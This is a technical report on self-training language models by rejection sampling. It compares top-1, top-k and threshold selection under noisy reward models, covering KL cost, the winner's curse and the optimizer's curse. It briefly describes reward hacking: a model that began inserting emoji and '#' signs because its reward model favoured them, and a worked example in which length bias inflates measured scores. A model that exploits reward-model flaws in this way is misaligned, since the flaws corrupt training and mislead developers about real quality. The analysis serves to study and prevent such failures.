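# Top-1, threshold and top-k selection under noisy reward models in self-training

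## Training a model on its own best-scored answers: the loop and the three selection rules

A large language model writes an answer by repeatedly sampling the next piece of text from a probability distribution. The same prompt therefore usually yields different answers on different runs, and often one is better than another. Self-training uses this variation to get training data without anyone writing new answers by hand. Developers sample several answers to each prompt, score them with a second model, keep the ones that score well, and train the language model to produce more answers like those.

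The technique is part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert's textbook on those stages, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), covers it alongside the other methods that fit a model to human preferences. Researchers have published versions of it as "reward-ranked fine-tuning" and "reinforced self-training". Lambert's chapter on the method is titled *Rejection Sampling*, a statistics term for drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discarding the draws that fail a test.

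### The loop

1. Sample. Take a set of prompts and draw N answers to each from the current model; these are the candidates. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, suggests 10 to 30 or more per prompt, at a temperature (the setting for how random the sampling is) of 0.7 to 1.0. With too few candidates the selection is noisy, and near-identical ones leave nothing to choose between.
2. Score. Run each candidate, together with its prompt, through a reward model, which returns a single number.
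3. Select. Keep some of the candidates and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune. Train the language model on the kept answers exactly as one would train it on answers written by people, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of each.

The selection rule matters because, in this basic version, the reward model influences the language model only through the choice of which candidates to keep in step 3. A kept answer that scored 0.6 counts as much in training as one that scored 0.9. Discarded answers are not used at all, so training does not push the model away from them.

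Developers can run the loop once or in rounds, drawing fresh candidates from the newly trained model each time. In *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the reward levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 candidates per prompt, and after 15 to 18 rounds with 8. Sampling is the most compute-intensive step, so *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) drew candidates only once or twice and fine-tuned several times on each batch. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) ran a few rounds of a simplified form of ReST on mathematics and programming problems, where the score can simply be correct or incorrect.

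Best-of-N sampling stops after step 3 and gives the user the top-scoring answer. It leaves the model unchanged and requires N times as much sampling for every query. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

The usual alternative to the loop is online reinforcement learning, where the developer keeps sampling and scoring answers as the weights change. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Because the loop separates sampling from training, Dong and colleagues had to load only one model at a time, while PPO needed four, and they could read the selected answers before training on them.

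### Reward models and what their scores measure

A reward model is typically itself a language model, with an extra output layer that gives one number for a whole answer. Its training data are comparisons: a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most developers then fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

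$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Lambert calls the formula that converts scores to probabilities a useful approximation that has remained in use because it worked in early experiments.

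The score s estimates the true reward r, which is how good the answer is by the standard the raters were meant to apply. Nobody observes r directly. The estimate can be wrong because raters disagree with each other and with themselves, and because they compare only a tiny sample of the answers a model could give. A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that merely accompanied good answers in the data. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

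Dong and colleagues trained a reward model with about 3 billion parameters on a public set of conversations that Anthropic had collected. On held-out comparisons, it gave the higher score to the answer the rater preferred about 76% of the time, and a 13-billion-parameter version did so about 82% of the time. Raters are inconsistent, so even a perfect estimate of r would score below 100%, and the shortfall from 100% overstates the reward model's own error by an unknown amount. Even so, a bad answer could easily get the highest score.

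An earlier reward model from the same team had a cruder fault. It favoured answers that contained emoji or the "#" sign, and the language model soon began putting both at random places in its answers. The team noticed because the selected answers became much less varied, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected samples before fine-tuning.

Such errors also make a high average score weaker evidence of quality. When Gulcehre and colleagues had human raters judge translations from several variants of their method, every variant beat the supervised baseline, but the raters ranked the variants differently from the reward model. Because human judgements are slow and expensive, experiments on selection often replace r with the score from a larger "gold" reward model and use a smaller, less accurate model to select answers. This shows how far s and r diverge, assuming the gold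 model is right.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's test comparisons was a strong signal of how useful it would be for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, good accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because much depended on the training setup.

Discussions of how hard to select also consider how far training has moved the model, usually measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over many answers drawn from the new model, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the new model gives an answer and the probability the old model gave it. The unit is the nat, and two identical models are 0 nats apart. If the new model never gives the worse half of the old model's answers and doubles the probability of each of the others, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

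A reward model is most reliable on the kind of answers it was trained to compare. Gulcehre and colleagues found that theirs generalised worse as the language model moved away from its starting point. To limit this movement, reinforcement learning methods commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one. The basic loop has no such penalty, and how far the model moves in a round depends largely on how strict the selection is.

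### Three rules, and two ways to rank

Top-1 selection keeps the highest-scored of the N candidates. Top-k selection keeps the k highest, so top-1 is the case k = 1. The share kept, k/N, is the selection fraction. Threshold selection keeps every candidate that scores above a cutoff. The cutoff can be a fixed score, in which case the number of candidates kept isn't known beforehand, or a quantile such as "the best tenth", which fixes the number and lets the cutoff vary.

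A separate choice is which answers to rank together. Per-prompt selection ranks the N answers to each prompt among themselves, while pooled selection ranks the answers to all prompts in one list. With many prompts, the two methods can select quite different training sets.

Lambert illustrates the difference with a small matrix of made-up scores, for five prompts with four answers each.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
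|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Top-1 selection within each prompt keeps one answer from every row, with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The pooled top 5 also keeps five answers, but it takes both the 0.9 and the 0.7 from prompt 3 and nothing from prompt 5, whose best answer scores only 0.6. Lambert works through these two rules. On the same matrix, a threshold that accepts scores of 0.6 and above keeps eight answers, and top-2 selection within each prompt keeps ten.

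| Rule | Answers kept | Kept from prompts 1 to 5 | Mean score of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 per prompt | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.76 |
| Pooled top 5 | 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0.78 |
| Cutoff at 0.6, inclusive | 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.71 |
| Top-2 per prompt | 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.67 |
| No selection | 20 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.51 |

The mean score necessarily falls as the rule loosens, because a looser rule lets in lower scores. By definition, the pooled top 5 has the highest mean score of any five answers in the matrix.

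If an answer has to score strictly more than 0.6, the three answers at exactly 0.6 drop out, and the five that remain are again the pooled top 5. A single cutoff for every prompt compares all the answers on a common scale, so it is a pooled rule even if it isn't described as one. A quantile cutoff over the whole batch is the same as pooled top-k.

Pooled selection favours prompts the model already answers well, and Lambert warns that it "can bias toward easy prompts". With correct-or-incorrect scores, as in *Beyond Human Data*, an easy problem may contribute dozens of correct solutions, while a problem the model never solves contributes none, even though training on it might have been the most useful.

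If the reward model is trained on comparisons, the data also don't determine the overall level of its scores for each prompt. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula contains only score differences, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Suppose the four scores for prompt 5 were all 0.3 higher, at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The reward model would fit the raters' choices equally well, and top-1 selection within each prompt would keep the same five answers. But the pooled top 5 would now include two answers from prompt 5 and none from prompt 1, and the cutoff at 0.6 would keep eleven answers instead of eight.

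Dong and colleagues first described their method as ranking a whole batch together, but the final version ranks samples within each prompt. They made the change because the prompt has a large effect on the score, and they call comparison across prompts "meaningless". They note that a pooled ranking uses samples more efficiently when the scores are comparable. Scores are probably comparable in one of their early experiments, where the reward was a classifier that rates how positive a film review sounds.

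### Where the rules come from

Developers were selecting answers by score before the practice had a name. Lambert lists WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system with a web browser, and Anthropic's early "helpful and harmless" assistant among the projects that did so. In April 2023 Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT, a method that fine-tunes a model on its top-ranked answers. That August Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind published ReST, which keeps answers that pass a score threshold and raises the threshold as training continues. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) pairs the best candidate with the worst as a synthetic comparison for training a better reward model.

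The loop has since become routine. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), a study of language models that learn by working together, describes ReST as "commonly used in post-training". Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its area and says that it has no canonical implementation and no good explanation of why it works so well. The literature offers little guidance on which prompts to use, how to pick the reward model, or when in post-training to run the loop, and many of the choices come down to trying them. Lambert adds in his lecture that nobody has released a fully open reproduction, and guesses that reward models take some subtle tricks to train.

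There is little settled practice for choosing between top-1, top-k and a threshold. The scores alone cannot settle the choice, because the answers selected by the strictest rule always have the highest scores. *Don't lie to your friends* describes a version of this problem in which some of the highest-scoring transcripts were lucky guesses, and training on them would not have taught a policy that works in general. Its method therefore first looks for sequences of actions that reliably score well, then takes the best transcript that follows such a sequence.

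In Lambert's matrix, the two highest-scoring answers to prompt 1 score 0.7 and 0.5. If the reward model is off by a few tenths, the answer scored 0.5 may be the better one, but top-1 selection would discard it. Top-2 selection would keep both, so the model would also train on the worse answer. How should the selection rule change when the scores are wrong?

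## What each selection rule gives the model to imitate

Suppose for now that the score is exact, so a higher score always means a better answer. The model still learns something different under each selection rule, because each rule produces a different mix of answers in the training set. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fine-tuned model would give answers in the same proportions as the training set. Real training stops short of that, but the mix of kept answers is still the target, and we can calculate it with simple probability.

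### How much more common each answer becomes

The mix is easier to describe by rank than by score. Let u be the quantile of an answer's score among all the answers the old model might give to the same prompt, so an answer at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. If the old model has very many possible answers and no two share a score, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over random draws.

A rule makes an answer more common to the extent that the answer is likelier than average to survive selection. Bayes' rule turns this into a density relative to the old model:

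$$g(u) = \frac{P(\text{survives} \mid u)}{P(\text{survives})}$$

If g(u) = 2, answers at that quantile are twice as common in the training set as in the old model's own output.

Under top-1 selection, an answer survives only if the other N−1 candidates all score lower. Each does so with probability u, so the chance is $u^{N-1}$. One candidate in N survives overall, which gives

$$g_{\text{top-1}}(u) = N\,u^{N-1}$$

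Under top-k selection, an answer survives if at most k−1 of the others beat it. Each of the others beats it with probability 1−u, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution. The overall survival rate is k/N, and therefore

$$g_{\text{top-}k}(u) = \frac{N}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{N-1}{j}\,u^{N-1-j}(1-u)^{j}$$

Setting k = 1 gives the top-1 formula. A cutoff that accepts the top fraction p of the old model's answers has the simpler formula g(u) = 1/p above the cutoff and 0 below it. The cutoff is a quantile over all the answers the old model could give to that prompt, so keeping the best quarter of eight sampled answers is a different rule, top-2 of 8.

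| Quantile u | Top-1 of 8 | Top-2 of 8 | Top quarter by cutoff | Top eighth by cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.68 | 2.31 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.83 | 3.40 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Top-1 of 8 and the top eighth both keep one answer in eight on average, and neither makes any answer more than eight times as common as it was before selection. In general, the limit is one divided by the selection fraction. Carey (2019) proves this for the quantile cutoff in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Jessica Taylor had earlier proposed this cutoff, under the name "quantilization", as a way to restrain systems that pursue a flawed objective. The limit also holds for top-k, because an answer's chance of surviving can't exceed 1, but top-k reaches it only at the very top of the score range. The quantile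 rule reaches it for every answer above the cutoff, so no distribution that respects the same limit has a higher mean score.

### The KL cost of each rule

The KL divergence from the old model is the average of ln g(u) over the kept answers. With a cutoff, g(u) is 1/p for every kept answer, so the divergence is ln(1/p). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this as the negative logarithm of the probability that a sample is accepted.

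For top-1 the average is ln N plus (N−1) times the average of ln u over the winners. The best of N evenly spread quantiles has an average ln u of −1/N, so

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{top-1}} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With eight candidates, the KL divergence of top-1's selections from the old model's output is log 8 − 7/8 = 1.20 nats, against log 8 = 2.08 for a cutoff at the top eighth. OpenAI describes best-of-n as roughly like taking a slice off the top of the distribution, and the (N−1)/N term, here 7/8, corrects that approximation. A batch of eight sometimes contains nothing very good, and top-1 keeps the best of it anyway, which leaves the training set closer to the old model's output. Top-k with k above 1 has no comparably short formula, but the integral is easy to evaluate and gives 0.83 nats for top-2 of 8.

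The KL divergence that top-1 selection produces from the original model grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, N, so doubling N adds at most 0.69 nats. OpenAI reports reaching about 10 nats with reinforcement learning in settings such as summarisation, and estimates that best-of-n would need around 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence. A threshold that moved the model 10 nats in one round would accept about one answer in 22,000.

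*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the top-1 formula, which earlier work often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is, while the formula grows without limit. At N = 8 the true value is 0.67 nats and the formula gives 1.20.

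The error is small when the model rarely draws the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. With eight candidates and no answer likelier than one in 10,000, this bound is about 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for essays and conversations, but much less so for yes-or-no questions.

The KL divergence also measures changes in the text only roughly. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found large differences in answer length between trained models that the estimated divergence did not reflect. They add that an estimate from a finite sample can be badly wrong. They see it as an advantage of best-of-n that choosing N sets the divergence in advance, so it doesn't have to be estimated during training.

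### Selection as reinforcement learning on a reshaped reward

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks like a different method from selection. With p for the old model, q for the new one and α for the weight of the penalty, its objective is:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_q[r] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The solution is the old distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\alpha}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. This is called an exponential tilt.

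Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, show that selection solves the same kind of problem with a different reward. They call the general method GRAFT and wrote it for diffusion models, the family behind many image generators, but the proof does not depend on the kind of model. It covers any rule under which an answer's chance of surviving never falls as its score or its rank in the batch rises. By Bayes' rule, selection multiplies each answer's old probability by its chance of surviving, up to a constant. The tilt multiplies it by $e^{\hat r/\alpha}$, up to a constant. The two coincide if

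$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha} = \ln P(\text{survives} \mid x)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reshaped reward. Write F(s) for the share of the old model's answers that score below s, which is the quantile u again. Then the reshaped reward, divided by α, is:

- for top-1 of N, (N−1) ln F(s);
- for top-k, the logarithm of the binomial sum in the density above;
- for a cutoff, zero for every accepted answer and minus infinity for every rejected one.

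For top-1 selection among M candidates, Anil and colleagues give M ln F in their running text, but the correct expression is (M−1) ln F. Their general formula gives this result, as does their separate treatment of two candidates, where the answer is ln F. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) reach the same exponent by a different method in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*.

The theorem gives the reward that each selection rule in effect optimizes, which can then be compared with the score itself. It doesn't show that selection is a good use of a given amount of KL divergence. Any distribution over the old model's answers solves a problem of this form for some reward, namely the logarithm of its density ratio to the old model.

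For top-1, the reshaped reward differs a good deal from the score. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution and N = 8, moving an answer from the median to the 60th percentile raises its score by 0.25 standard deviations and its reshaped reward by 1.28. Moving it from the 90th to the 99th percentile raises the score by 1.04 standard deviations but the reshaped reward by only 0.67. Top-1 selection therefore mostly steers the model away from poor and middling answers, and distinguishes rather weakly between good and excellent ones. A cutoff is cruder at both ends, since it treats an answer just above it exactly like the best answer the model can produce.

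The reshaped reward for top-1 and top-k also depends only on rank, so the size of the gaps between scores has no effect. Top-1 of 8 moves the model 1.20 nats on a prompt whether the answers are nearly equal or range from terrible to superb, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning moves it further when the scores vary more. Suppose two prompts have normally distributed scores with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. Top-1 of 8 raises the mean score by 0.71 on the first and 2.14 on the second, for a total gain of 2.85 and a total movement of 2.41 nats. Dividing the same 2.41 nats between the prompts to maximise the total gain would put nine tenths of the movement on the second prompt and increase the gain to 3.47.

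Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for a single prompt, top-1 selection matches the exponential tilt only if (N−1) ln F(s) is linear in s, where F(s) is the share of answers scoring below s. F(s) must then grow exponentially up to some maximum score and stop there. Normally distributed scores do not have that shape, so top-1 selection on them must fall short of the best available trade-off.

### What the rules gain when scores are normal

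Measuring the shortfall requires the largest possible gain in mean score for a given KL divergence. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tilting this distribution by $e^{\beta s}$ shifts its mean to β without changing its spread, and the KL divergence from the original is β²/2. Because the tilt solves the penalised problem, no other distribution at the same divergence has a higher mean. The largest possible gain is therefore √(2·KL) standard deviations.

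| Rule | Mean gain (standard deviations) | KL (nats) | Best possible gain at that KL | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 of 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 92% |
| Top eighth by cutoff | 1.65 | 2.08 | 2.04 | 81% |
| Top-2 of 8 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 88% |
| Top quarter by cutoff | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.67 | 76% |
| Top-4 of 8 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 82% |
| Top half by cutoff | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 68% |

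These figures were calculated for this report from the three densities and the standard expected values for eight ranked normal draws (the highest averages 1.424 and the second-highest 0.852). Two integration methods gave the same divergences for top-2 and top-4 to two decimal places.

At the same selection fraction, the cutoff always gains more and moves the model further. At the same divergence, it gains less. The top-quarter cutoff gains 1.27 at a divergence of 1.39 nats, while top-1 of 10 gains 1.54 at 1.40. Top-1 of 8 also gains more than the top-quarter cutoff, and it moves the model less. The cutoff uses divergence less efficiently because it excludes answers just below the line and gives the best answers no more weight than those just above it.

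The top-quarter cutoff needs less sampling than top-1 of 10, however, averaging four draws per kept answer instead of ten. At four draws per kept answer, top-1 of 4 gains 1.03 and drifts 0.64 nats, top-2 of 8 gains 1.14 and drifts 0.83, and the cutoff gains 1.27 and drifts 1.39. Top-k approaches the cutoff as batches grow at a fixed selection fraction. A developer short of computing power therefore has a reason to prefer the cutoff, and one worried about drift has a reason to prefer top-1. The mathematics doesn't determine how many extra draws a one-nat reduction in drift is worth.

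Top-1 gets closer to the best possible gain as candidates are added, but slowly, reaching 93% of it with 100 candidates and 94% with 1,000. This is consistent with *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), which proves that best-of-N and KL-constrained reinforcement learning converge as answers grow long, if N grows exponentially with their length. The proof treats the words of an answer as independent, but Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend it to text in which each word depends on the ones before it, provided that the reward is a sum of local contributions. Both results describe a limit that is far from eight or sixteen candidates.

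The square-root pattern doesn't depend on scores being normally distributed. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, the gain can't exceed R√(KL/2). This bound can be loose. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, top-1 of 8 gains 0.39, while the bound is 0.78.

Developers could in principle sample exactly from the exponential tilt with a classical method that Anil and colleagues restate. It accepts each sampled answer with a probability that rises exponentially with its score and equals 1 at the maximum possible score. In practice, the probability of acceptance is often tiny. Soft best-of-N is a compromise that draws N candidates and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. One setting adjusts it anywhere from no selection to top-1. Interest in it comes mostly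 from noisy scores, where Aminian and colleagues find that it can do better than top-1.

### Judging by wins instead of points

A mean gain in score is meaningful only if differences between scores are, and Gui and colleagues argue that they often aren't, because preference comparisons determine the order of answers but not their scale. They judge rules by the win rate, the chance that an answer from the new model beats a fresh answer from the old one. With an exact score, this is the average quantile of the kept answers. For top-1 selection from N candidates, it is N/(N+1) whatever the distribution of scores, or 88.9% with eight candidates.

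By this measure, top-1 selection is nearly optimal. The best distribution for a given KL divergence tilts the old model exponentially in u instead of in s, and Gui and colleagues find that its win rate exceeds that of top-1 by less than one percentage point at every N. The gap is largest at N = 2 and falls below a tenth of a point at N = 8. The top-quarter cutoff wins 87.5% of the time, compared with a best possible rate of about 90.8% at its KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Under a different test, in which an algorithm may only draw answers and score them, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves best-of-N optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. It contrasts this with earlier findings that best-of-N is statistically suboptimal for expected reward.

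The choice between mean score and win rate depends on whether the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly. If it does, a two-point difference in score corresponds to a specific rate at which raters would prefer one answer, and the mean score is informative. If the formula is only a convenient way to turn comparisons into numbers, the win rate is the safer measure, and the case for top-1 over a cutoff is stronger.

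### Prompts that a cutoff leaves empty

The rules also differ in how many answers they keep per prompt, which the densities don't show. Top-1 and top-k keep the same number for every prompt. A threshold that accepts the top fraction $p$ of answers keeps none of $N$ draws with probability $(1-p)^N$. With eight draws and $p = 1/8$, 34% of prompts contribute no answers, 39% contribute exactly one, and the rest contribute two or more. The average is still one answer per prompt, as with top-1.

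A cutoff at the top quarter leaves 10% of prompts with no selected candidates, and a cutoff at the top half leaves 0.4%. Drawing more candidates also reduces this share. With a cutoff at the top eighth, it takes 23 draws per prompt to bring the share below 5%. Drawing more does not help if the cutoff tightens in proportion. With N draws and a cutoff at the top 1/N, the share settles near 37% as N grows.

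These numbers hold only if the right quantile is known for each prompt, and estimating it would take many samples. Using one cutoff score for all prompts makes the imbalance worse. Suppose that scores on every prompt have a standard deviation of 1, that the cutoff is 1, and that average scores differ between prompts. A prompt whose answers average 1 gets half of them accepted, and eight draws almost never leave it empty. A prompt whose answers average 0 gets 16% accepted and is empty 25% of the time. One whose answers average −1 gets about 2% accepted and is empty 83% of the time. The first prompt contributes 22 times as many training examples as the last. The model must also change by 0.69 nats to match the accepted answers on the first prompt, but by 3.78 nats on the last, in the few cases where the last supplies any examples.

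## How reward-model noise inflates the scores of selected samples

Real reward models make errors, and a rule that ranks answers by score favours answers with lucky errors as well as good answers. The kept answers are usually better than average, but by less than their scores suggest. The simplest way to work out how much less is to treat the score as true reward plus an error:

$$s = r + e$$

All three quantities are measured from the average for the same prompt, so each has a mean of zero. Suppose that r and e are both normally distributed and that they are independent, so that knowing an answer's true reward tells us nothing about its error. Their variances then add up to the variance of the score, $\sigma_s^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2$. The share that comes from true reward is the reliability of the score:

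$$h^2 = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

When two quantities are jointly normal, the average of one given the other lies on a straight line. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the quantity we know. The covariance of r and s is $\sigma_r^2$, because the error contributes nothing to it, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = h^2 s$$

With a reliability of 0.5, an answer that scores 2 points above average is worth 1 point above average, give or take.

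A selection rule sees only the score, so this relation holds for every answer it keeps and also for their average. Let κ be the rule's mean gain when scores follow a standard normal distribution, which is 1.42 for top-1 of 8 and 1.14 for top-2 of 8. Then:

- the kept answers' mean score advantage is $\sigma_s\kappa$;
- their mean true advantage is $h^2\sigma_s\kappa$;
- the difference, $(1-h^2)\,\sigma_s\kappa$, is the winner's curse.

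The winner's curse gets its name from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note that this bias is worst when the winner has many close competitors. They also extend their statistical correction to the top k winners, since those are overestimated too.

### The breeder's equation and the optimizer's curse

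Animal and plant breeders have used the second formula for decades as the breeder's equation, $R = h^2 S$. The selection differential S is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the population average, and R is how far their offspring's average lies above it. If the chosen cows give 10 litres more than the herd average and the heritability $h^2$ is 0.3, their daughters give 3 litres more. The other 7 litres came from pasture, health and other chance effects that cows don't pass on. The textbook chapter *Selection Response* also writes the equation as $R = i\,h^2\sigma_p$, where $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the observed trait and i is the selection intensity. The second formula has the same form, with the score in place of the trait and κ in place of i.

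The third formula is a case of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) described for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that when analysts recommend the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than estimated, even if the analysts don't overestimate any option on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the option with the highest true value B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates. So A's overestimate averages zero or more. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions, which matter only for the size of the curse.

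In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, all the options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winner is overestimated by 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original article reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the article's simulation. With three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22. The best option wins 73% of the time in that case, so the overestimate can be sizeable even when the choice is usually right.

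Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand. In the normal model, this means multiplying every score by $h^2$. The adjusted scores are right on average, but the order of the candidates doesn't change, so top-1 selection picks the same answer as before.

### What loosening does when half the variance is error

Suppose true reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1, so the reliability is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41.

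| Rule | Mean score advantage | Mean true advantage | Winner's curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top eighth by cutoff | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Top-1 of 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Top quarter by cutoff | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top-2 of 8 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Top-4 of 8 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Half of the apparent advantage is error under every rule. Moving from top-1 to top-2 lowers both the winner's curse and the true advantage by 0.20. The split changes with reliability but is the same for every rule, because κ appears in both formulas and cancels from their ratio.

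Top-1 selection is still the best single choice among a prompt's eight candidates, because expected true reward rises with the score. The cutoff at the top eighth has a higher average only because it keeps nothing from about a third of prompts.

Noise doesn't change how the selection rules compare on drift either, because each rule's KL divergence stays the same and every true gain shrinks by the same factor, including the largest gain that any method using only these scores could get.

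When the reward model is noisier, the selected answers have higher scores but lower true reward. The next table shows this for top-1 selection from 8 answers, with the standard deviation of true reward fixed at 1.

| Standard deviation of error | Reliability | Random pairs ranked correctly | Score advantage | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 85% | 1.59 | 1.27 |
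| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 65% | 3.18 | 0.64 |

A developer who compared these four reward models by the average score of the answers they select would choose the worst one. Halving the reward model's error from 1 to 0.5 raises the true advantage from 1.01 to 1.27. Doubling the candidates from 8 to 16 instead raises it about as much, to 1.25, but moves the trained model further from where it started.

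The third column follows from the normal model, in which the reward model ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(h)/\pi$. The column gives a rough idea of which reliabilities are realistic. Dong and colleagues measured 76% and 82% agreement with raters, which would imply reliabilities of about 0.53 and 0.71 if the raters were always right. Rater mistakes would make the true reliabilities higher, but they would be lower if the candidates that one model draws for one prompt are more alike than the pairs in the test data.

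### What the model learns from the errors

These figures describe the training set. The effect on the fine-tuned model depends on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Suppose they don't, and the reward model overrates one answer because of an odd turn of phrase and another because of an unusual name. These accidents have nothing in common, so over thousands of prompts they push the language model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. The true quality of the kept answers is something they share, and the model can learn it. Its fresh answers then come with fresh errors that average zero. With top-1 of 8 at a reliability of 0.5, the training answers score 2.01 above the old average, but new answers from a model that had learned everything learnable would score 1.01 above it. The drop may look like a failure of training, but it is just the winner's curse disappearing. (Rescoring the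 original answers wouldn't reveal it, because a reward model normally gives the same answer the same score each time.)

Errors cancel well only with enough data. If a feature of the answers is unrelated to the score, its average among $m$ kept answers will differ by chance from its average before selection by roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, which is 0.1 with 100 answers and 0.01 with 10,000. With 100 prompts, keeping the top two answers to each instead of only the top one reduces this chance drift from 0.10 to 0.07. The true gain falls by 20%, but its ratio to the chance drift rises by 13%. This argument for looser selection still holds in the normal model, but it matters only when prompts are scarce.

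Systematic errors don't cancel. The emoji problem that Dong and colleagues ran into was of this kind. Length makes a convenient worked example. Suppose that raters don't care about length but the reward model does:

$$s = r + 0.5\,\ell + e$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length in standard deviations from the average. True reward has variance 1, the length term contributes 0.25, and the remaining independent error has variance 0.75, so the scores again have variance 2. Selection raises true reward and length in proportion to their covariances with the score, which are 1 and 0.5 respectively.

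| One round | Score of kept answers | True reward | Length | Independent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 of 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Top-2 of 8 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

After training, the inflation from independent error disappears, but the answers remain longer. Under top-1 selection, the new model's answers score 1.26 above the old average, and 0.25 of that gain comes from the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Anyone who checks progress with the same reward model will count that 0.25 as improvement.

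The next round starts from longer answers, and the same preference pushes length up again. Top-2 selection changes the model more slowly, but length still rises by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of true reward, so its answers are just as long as top-1's when it reaches the same true reward.

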